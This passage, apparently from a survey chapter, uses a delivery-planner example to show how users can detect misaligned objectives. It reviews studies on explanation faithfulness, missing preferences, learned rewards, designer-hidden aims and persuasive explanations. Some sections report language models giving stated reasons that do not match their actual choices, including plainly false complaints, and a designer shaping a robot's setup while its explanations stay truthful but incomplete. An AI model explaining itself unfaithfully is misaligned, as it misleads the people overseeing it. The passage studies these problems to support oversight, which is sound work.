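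Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tried to reconstruct such weights from language models' choices. Each problem offered two options, such as two drugs, with four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. They fitted a weight to each attribute, then calculated its contribution by multiplying the weight by the difference between the options, much as in the delivery example. On new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the attribute a model named as most important had the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. Some of this mismatch may come from the fitted weights, which also mispredicted about a fifth of the choices.

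Rastogi tested stated reasons more directly. Small open models chose between short profiles, mostly to answer questions about films and people, and named something missing from a profile they had rejected. One model said it rejected a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. It switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but not when he added an irrelevant sentence. For three models choosing among four options, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference wasn't significant for three other models, or for the first three when they had six options. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

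This test has the same weakness as the but-for standard. If B also arrived before noon, it would score 14, but the planner would still choose A because quiet roads and the electric van outweigh the toll. Anyone who knows the weights can work this out in advance. If a language model keeps choosing A after the same change, the dispatcher can't tell whether early arrival played no part or the model's other reasons were enough without it.

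Other evidence is more favourable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped people predict its answers to altered questions, although the benefit depended on the kind of alteration. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, so results from small models may understate what the best ones can do. It also found that prompting could make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging faithfulness by whether explanations help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs, but explanations that help on average can still mislead in a particular case.

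*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. A firm can do this by having a solver choose the route from written weights and a language model talk to the dispatcher. If the firm lets the language model choose the route, it should at least repeat each test many times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats its tests in this way, and counts a claimed cause as confirmed only if changing it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points. The dispatcher would then know how often an earlier arrival makes the model choose B, but not how much weight the earlier arrival has relative to the toll.

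## Using the explanation to judge whether the objective is right

Suppose the explanation of why the planner chose A over B passes every check, and the dispatcher understands it but still wants B. She may have misjudged B, or the firm may have given the planner a *misaligned objective*, one that ranks plans differently from the person it should serve. The explanation lists what the planner counted for and against B, so where she disagrees with that list is a clue to what went wrong.

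### Four reasons for still preferring the foil

| What the dispatcher says | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "I hadn't realised B couldn't use the electric van." | She overlooked a consequence | Nothing |
| "B does get there before noon. The bypass has opened." | The model of the world is wrong | The map |
| "I know all that, and I'd still rather save the toll." | A weight is wrong | The weights |
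| "None of that is why I want B." | A preference is missing | The list of preferences |

It makes sense to check first whether she overlooked a consequence, because checking takes almost no effort. Short explanations make this mistake likely because they leave out some of the differences. The system should show her all four differences with their weights and ask again. If she now prefers A, the explanation was too short and the objective can stay as it is.

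If she disputes a fact, the model may be wrong. According to the explanation, B arrives after noon, and someone who drives those roads can contradict that. If she is right, the firm should correct the map and solve the problem again with the same weights. Here the correction raises B's score from 9 to 14, still below A's 17. The map error was therefore not the whole reason the planner rejected B, and her preference for B still needs explaining.

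If she accepts the facts but not the trade-off, a weight is probably wrong. The explanation shows her that 11 points outweighed 3, but not which number she would change, so asking about C helps. If C is her favourite, she thinks the toll should outweigh the break, and changing either weight could correct the objective. If she prefers B to both A and C, the toll and the break must each weigh more than 11, if the other weights stay the same. The new weights will apply to every van, so before adopting them the firm should solve last month's deliveries again and check which plans change.

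A missing preference is the hardest fault to find, but two tests can help. If the foil isn't Pareto-optimal, no positive weights could make it win, so changing them won't help. For a Pareto-optimal foil like B, the system can ask the dispatcher to imagine another plan that satisfies exactly the same preferences by a different route. Any objective built from those five preferences gives both plans the same score. If she still prefers B, something outside the list matters to her. It may be a finer version of a preference already on the list. For example, B might arrive at 12:05 p.m. and the imagined plan at 6 p.m.

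### A customer nobody listed

Suppose the dispatcher wants B because it passes a bakery, and the owner, an old customer, likes to hand over the next order in person. None of the five preferences includes this reason, and the relevance standards can't add it because they only select from those five. The explanation still passes every check on scores, feasibility and optimality, since these use the same objective.

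The dispatcher's objection is the only sign that something is missing from the objective. A system that treats every objection as a complaint about weights will misread this one. It could raise the weights on the toll and the break to 12 each, after which the planner returns B, the route she wanted, but for the wrong reason. The following week the bakery is shut, the same three plans are feasible, and the planner chooses B again. The delivery is late, and the driver has no order to collect.

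The right repair is a sixth preference, "pass the bakery", with a weight w. If only B passes the bakery, the scores are:

A = 17, B = 9 + w, C = 14

B beats A only if w, the bakery's weight, is above 8, which in whole numbers means at least 9. That is 1.5 times the weight of the driver's break, and the dispatcher should say whether the bakery matters that much to her. If she thinks it is worth 4, B scores only 13 and loses, so either the objective has another fault or she should accept A. If C also passes the bakery, it beats A once w is above 3 and stays 5 points ahead of B for any value of w. She would then have to explain why she wants B and not C.

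With w at 9, the planner returns B, and the bakery can appear in the explanation. Passing the bakery and avoiding the toll are together worth 12 points, while A's three advantages are worth 11. In a week when the bakery is shut, no plan satisfies the new preference, and the planner returns A again.

### Whether people notice a wrong weight

This diagnosis depends on people recognising that a plan doesn't suit them. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people do this. Participants imagined sending a robot across a building with a package. The robot's objective covered travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, but participants didn't know how much weight it gave each one.

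The researchers told each participant what to care about, so that each question had a right answer. A *cost profile* set a price in dollars for each unit of the three concerns, such as $1 per second of travel. Participants then judged whether the robot's route was the best available under that profile, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. The robot had used the participant's priorities in half the scenarios, and randomly chosen weights that didn't match them in the rest.

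The researchers recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They excluded seven who miscalculated the route's total cost or failed an easy test question. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw between one and three alternative routes, with what each would gain and lose. The other 49 saw no alternatives. Each person judged three routes, which gave 297 answers across 48 different questions.

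Sukkerd and colleagues report that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct. This can't be literally true, because people without explanations were already right more than a quarter of the time. The figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the researchers modelled their logarithm:

log-odds of a correct answer = 0.75 + 1.34E − 1.01M

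E is 1 for people with explanations and M is 1 when the objective is misaligned; otherwise they are 0. Explanations therefore multiply the odds by e^1.34, or about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Misalignment multiplies them by about 0.36, which the paper's discussion describes as "0.36 times less likely". For a typical participant and question, the formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

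| The robot's weights | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Don't match | 44% | 75% |

Explanations therefore made a correct answer about 1.3 times as likely when the weights matched and 1.7 times as likely when they didn't. This is still a large effect, and it is most useful when the objective is misaligned. Without an explanation, a typical participant accepted an unsuitable route more often than not, perhaps because a single route with plausible figures raises little suspicion.

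The results for confidence are more worrying. Explanations raised confidence by an average of 0.42 points, but participants were about as confident when judging misaligned plans as aligned ones (p = 0.89), even though they were wrong more often about the misaligned ones. With an explanation, a typical participant still accepted one unsuitable route in four, and average confidence for such routes was about 3.2 out of 4.

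The researchers also combined the two measures in a score from −4 to 4, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72. For misaligned plans, the model's estimated average is about −0.2 without explanations and 1.5 with them.

The experiment tested only one of the four faults. The profile and the robot's objective covered the same three concerns, so no preference was missing, and the map was accurate. Participants also knew exactly what each concern was worth to them, whereas a dispatcher rarely has prices for quiet roads. They could add up the cost of each alternative and reject the robot's route if one was cheaper, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the explanation's wording and how much from seeing other routes.

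### Finding a trade-off before there are weights

Sometimes nobody has chosen weights yet, and users must learn what is possible before they can decide what they want. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, tested whether explanations of goal conflicts help at this stage. Participants ticked the goals they wanted, received a plan that achieved them, and could then change their selection as often as they liked. Half could also ask why a plan missed a goal. A typical answer was that shopping before sports would mean missing a child's music lesson.

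The study used three planning problems, with 40 people for each. In one, two trucks delivered five packages on limited fuel. In another, a parent had to fit children's activities, shopping and a grandmother's errands into an afternoon. In the third, a Mars rover had limited power, storage and time. Participants could choose from 13 to 15 goals in each problem.

Participants had no personal stake in the plans, so the researchers gave each goal a fixed reward. Participants received £5 for about 40 minutes' work, plus a bonus of £1.50, £2 or £2.50 for reaching 60%, 80% or 100% of the highest possible total reward. Neither the planner nor the explanations used the goal rewards, so participants had to work out the best combination of goals themselves.

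| Problem | Results with explanations |
|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | Clearly better plans |
| Trucks | Higher average reward after the first 12 minutes |
| Mars rover | Higher average reward during the first 21 minutes |

The rover problem was hard for both groups, which each averaged about 80% of the possible reward after half an hour. People who had already used the tool on another problem did better on the rover problem, and explanations gave them a larger advantage. Participants who asked more questions tended to earn more, but the correlations were weak (about 0.3) and not statistically significant.

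Eifler and colleagues conclude only that explanations tend to help, and that finding calls for some caution because they excluded 11 people from the explanation group for never asking a question. They applied no equivalent test to the other group. People who never ask a question may also put less effort into the task, so excluding them from only one group could make the explanations look more useful than they were.

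The comments also show how users can misread a conflict. Three people were unsure whether achieving one goal in a conflict ruled out all the other goals or just one. The researchers answer that it rules out all of them, which is true only in the sense that the others can't all be achieved together with it. Because each conflict is minimal, giving up any one goal resolves it. A dispatcher who misunderstood this might think that avoiding the toll and keeping the break were incompatible, when B does both.

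Of the people who were given no explanations, 13 said they would have liked to ask about the rules of the problem, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. This was the most common kind of request, ahead of questions about which goals conflicted. This suggests that some objections to a plan at a delivery firm will come from uncertainty about what the planner assumes.

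The study measured how well people maximised rewards the researchers had assigned, not whether they could tell that an objective was wrong, so it is better evidence that conflict explanations help people choose weights than that they help people check weights someone else chose.

### What a foil reveals about its author

Users who can't name a missing preference may still reveal it through the plan they propose. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *RADAR-X*, treat a foil as evidence of such preferences. Their system helps a fire chief plan how to put out a fire. The chief can object to a plan by listing the actions she expected and their order. If no working plan can include them all, the system tells her what she has misunderstood about the task. It then suggests a new plan that keeps some of her actions.

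In the paper's example, the chief wants to send both small and big fire engines, post on social media and address the press herself. In the planner's model, the two kinds of engine can't go together, and a social media post rules out a separate address to the press. The system can respond in three ways:

- find the plan that keeps as many of her actions as possible
- show her each pair of clashing actions and ask which one to drop
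- show her every largest combination that works and ask her to choose.

A planner that keeps as many actions as possible doesn't need to ask the chief any further questions, but it may keep the wrong actions. In the example, it keeps the small engines and the press address, though the chief may care more about the big engines and the social media post. The other two approaches ask her, and each took about 30 seconds to compute. That time could rise steeply with longer foils, because the program searches through combinations of actions.

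In the delivery example, this approach has an advantage over any list of preferences because a foil consists of actions. If the dispatcher's foil includes driving past the bakery, the planner can keep that action without being given her reason for it. But without the reason, the planner can't apply her preference to next week's plan, and it might also keep a turn she included only because it was on her usual route.

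In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) try to recover the purpose behind a user's plan, even when the plan won't work. In their example, a user asks a robot to make tea. The nearest leaves are poor, and the user wants good ones but hasn't said so. The user suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb to the cupboard, take the good leaves and make the tea, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders.

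The robot can't follow the plan, but it can still work out what the user expected the plan to achieve. It simulates the plan in a model of the user's beliefs about the world. At the end of the simulation, there is tea, the leaves are good, and the ladder stands by the cupboard. The true goal must include the tea, may also include the good leaves or the ladder's position, and can't include anything outside this final state.

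The robot first looks for a plan that achieves every fact in the final state. If there is none, it asks about individual facts. One thing that makes a fact worth asking about is how well it would account for the user's suggestion:

P(fact f is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − lowest cost of achieving the stated goal and f|)

Both costs come from the user's model, and β sets how rational the method assumes the user to be. Fetching a ladder is a lot of trouble for a cup of tea, but reasonable if the tea is good, so the good leaves get a high probability. Using the ladder also gets a high probability, so the robot still has to ask the user.

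The same reasoning works for the bakery. If a delivery plan's score is the total weight of the preferences it violates, B scores 11 and C scores 6. If the dispatcher only wanted to avoid the toll, B would be a strange choice, because C also avoids it and scores 5 lower. If she wants to pass the bakery, B has the lowest score of any plan that does so, and the difference is 0. With β at 1, the bakery gets about 150 times the probability of the toll. But any other landmarks that only B passes would get the same probability, so the system has to ask the dispatcher about them.

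Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that these questions have to be specific. Asking the user whether tea is all she wants would fail, because people leave out conditions they can't imagine anyone breaking. She wouldn't think to specify that tea needs water, but she can answer the question "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" Likewise, a dispatcher may say that a list of preferences is complete and then object at once to a plan that misses the bakery.

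Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their method on 25 standard planning problems after removing one condition from each goal. In 13 of them, the program found a plan that achieved everything the user could have wanted, so it asked no questions. In the worst case, it asked an average of 29 questions, compared with the 55 needed to ask about every fact. The tests involved no human users and gave the program an accurate model of the user's beliefs, which a real system would have to estimate.

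### Testing an objective that a program has learned

Some systems learn their objective from examples of good and bad behaviour, so nobody has written down the objective's weights. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to test what such a system has learned. In its example, a self-driving car learns from drives in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. The drives never include a dog on its own. They fit the rule "stop for pedestrians or dogs", but they also fit "stop only for pedestrians with dogs", and a car following the second rule might hit a stray.

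A person can expose this mistake without staging an encounter with a stray. The method, called REVEALE, repeats these steps:

1. The program learns the objective that best fits its examples.
2. A tester picks a familiar situation, such as a person crossing with two dogs.
3. The program reports how good or bad it considers that situation and how much each feature contributed.
4. If the dogs' contribution is too low, the tester rejects the explanation.
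5. The program shows an explanation from another objective that also fits the examples, and the tester picks the better of the two.
6. The program updates its objective and repeats the test until every explanation passes.

Choosing between a pair of explanations can rule out many candidate objectives at once. If the objective is a weighted sum and the pairs are random, each choice halves the remaining candidates on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99% of them. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real pairs aren't random, and their experiments with weighted sums used 64 pairs.

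Some explanations, such as one that calls the toll "an important factor", show how strongly a feature counts but not whether it counts for or against a plan. With n features, even a perfect explanation of this kind can leave 2ⁿ possible objectives, or 32 for the five delivery preferences. In the experiments, such explanations showed that the dogs mattered but not whether the car should approach or avoid them.

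Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five simulated worlds, where it predicted the intended rankings of behaviour better than programs that learned only from examples. More examples didn't close the gap, because they came from the same source and so lacked the same situations. With weighted sums, accuracy stopped improving after 128 examples. The paper reports no study with human testers, who would probably make mistakes. The method also explains objectives using only features the program already represents. A tester could correct the weight given to dogs, but would find no weight for a bakery if the program didn't represent bakeries.

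### Disagreeing with the rule

A user can accept every fact and value the planner uses and still object to how it combines them. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets users compare plans under different ethical rules. A user who suspects that a plan is wrong can ask for one that satisfies a particular principle. The system treats the principle like any other constraint in a user's question and explains how the resulting plan differs morally from the original.

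The researchers illustrate the principles with the trolley problem. A train is about to kill five people, and a conductor can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one. They treat neither pulling the lever nor doing nothing as bad in itself.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology: take no action that is bad in itself | Permissible | Permissible |
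| Utilitarianism: reach the best possible outcome | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Do no harm: cause no bad outcome | Not permissible | Permissible |

Everyone in this example agrees on what will happen and how bad it is, so changing the weights wouldn't settle the argument. In the user study, both contrastive and non-contrastive explanations helped people understand the robot's moral reasoning, and the contrastive ones were more effective in some circumstances.

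A planner that adds up weights works much like the utilitarian rule, because enough small advantages can outweigh any drawback. Suppose the dispatcher believes that no driver should ever miss a break. Raising the weight on breaks to 12 protects the break today, but another plan that skips a break might have 13 points of other advantages. She wants a hard constraint, so the firm should treat the break as one instead of as a preference.

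### Whose objective it is

The explanations so far treat the objective and the environment as given, but somebody designed both and may have had other aims. In *Who Am I Dealing With?*, Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025) argue that explaining only the program's choices can hide this. In their example, an operator guides a robot to a flag. The designer wants the robot to pass some advertisements, so they turned it to face a certain way and placed boxes that make the other route too narrow. If the operator asks about the detour, the system can truthfully reply that the robot is too wide for the gap, without explaining why the gap is narrow.

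Their explanation gives the operator enough information to see that every best plan passes the advertisements. It also shows, where possible, what the designer could have arranged differently, such as the robot's starting direction, so that a best plan would avoid them. Caglar and colleagues note that the designer may prefer to hide this, so the explanation should come from an independent program. That program needs a guess about what the designer wants and which parts of the setup the designer controlled.

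Suppose the delivery firm's planner came from a company that also runs the toll road, and the company chose the weight of 3 for avoiding the toll. The explanation of A over B would still be true. Someone checking the plan independently would start from the suspicion that the company wants vans on its road, and would find that the only best plan uses it and that a weight above 6 would have sent the van another way. This wouldn't prove that the company had a motive, since 3 might be a sensible default, but the dispatcher would know which number to question and who chose it.

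### Whether an explanation can sell a bad plan

The main objection to using explanations this way is that a fluent one may persuade people to accept an objective they should reject. Caglar and colleagues cite research in which simple explanations led people to trust a system without good reason, and even to accept decisions against their own interests. Zehtabi and colleagues found that explanations made students less inclined to complain about outcomes the researchers had deliberately made unfavourable.

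How a system presents the facts may also affect whether people accept its plan. Valmeekam and colleagues asked 35 students to choose a delivery plan, then suggested a different one that made sense only given two facts the researchers had withheld. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 20 asked why the system had chosen its plan. They received both facts at once, and 42% accepted the plan. The other 12 asked why the system hadn't chosen theirs. They received one fact and could ask for the second. Of those who asked for it, 83% accepted the plan. The groups were small and students chose which question to ask, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. Accepting the plan was reasonable in this study, but if receiving the facts in stages makes people more likely to accept a good plan, it could also make them more likely to accept a bad one.

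Sukkerd and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Their participants rejected misaligned plans more often with explanations than without, and they found no significant sign that explanations helped less when the objective was misaligned. Withholding the explanation would not have protected these participants, because most would have accepted the bad plan anyway.

The exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues was less encouraging, since seeing a predicted foil didn't make people less likely to follow wrong advice. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it seems especially important that the robot's users had a list of prices to check each route against, while people choosing exercises had only their own limited knowledge. An explanation can help someone reject a bad plan if she already has a standard to judge it by, but otherwise she may adopt the standard in the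 explanation.

A dispatcher should therefore write down what matters about a delivery before she reads why the planner chose its route. Because this takes effort, a firm might ask for it only when reviewing the weights. The explanation should also make clear whose judgement it reports. Sukkerd and colleagues' template ends by saying that the improvement "is not worth" the loss, which sounds like a fact about the routes. It could instead say, "Under the firm's current weights, the toll counts for less than arriving before noon." This gives the same reason and makes clear that the dispatcher can dispute the weights.

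A firm can also measure the risk itself. Before some deliveries, it could secretly change a weight, let the planner choose and explain a route, and count how often dispatchers object. It would have to restore the right plan before the van left. It could also remove a preference from the objective to test whether dispatchers notice, which none of these experiments measured.
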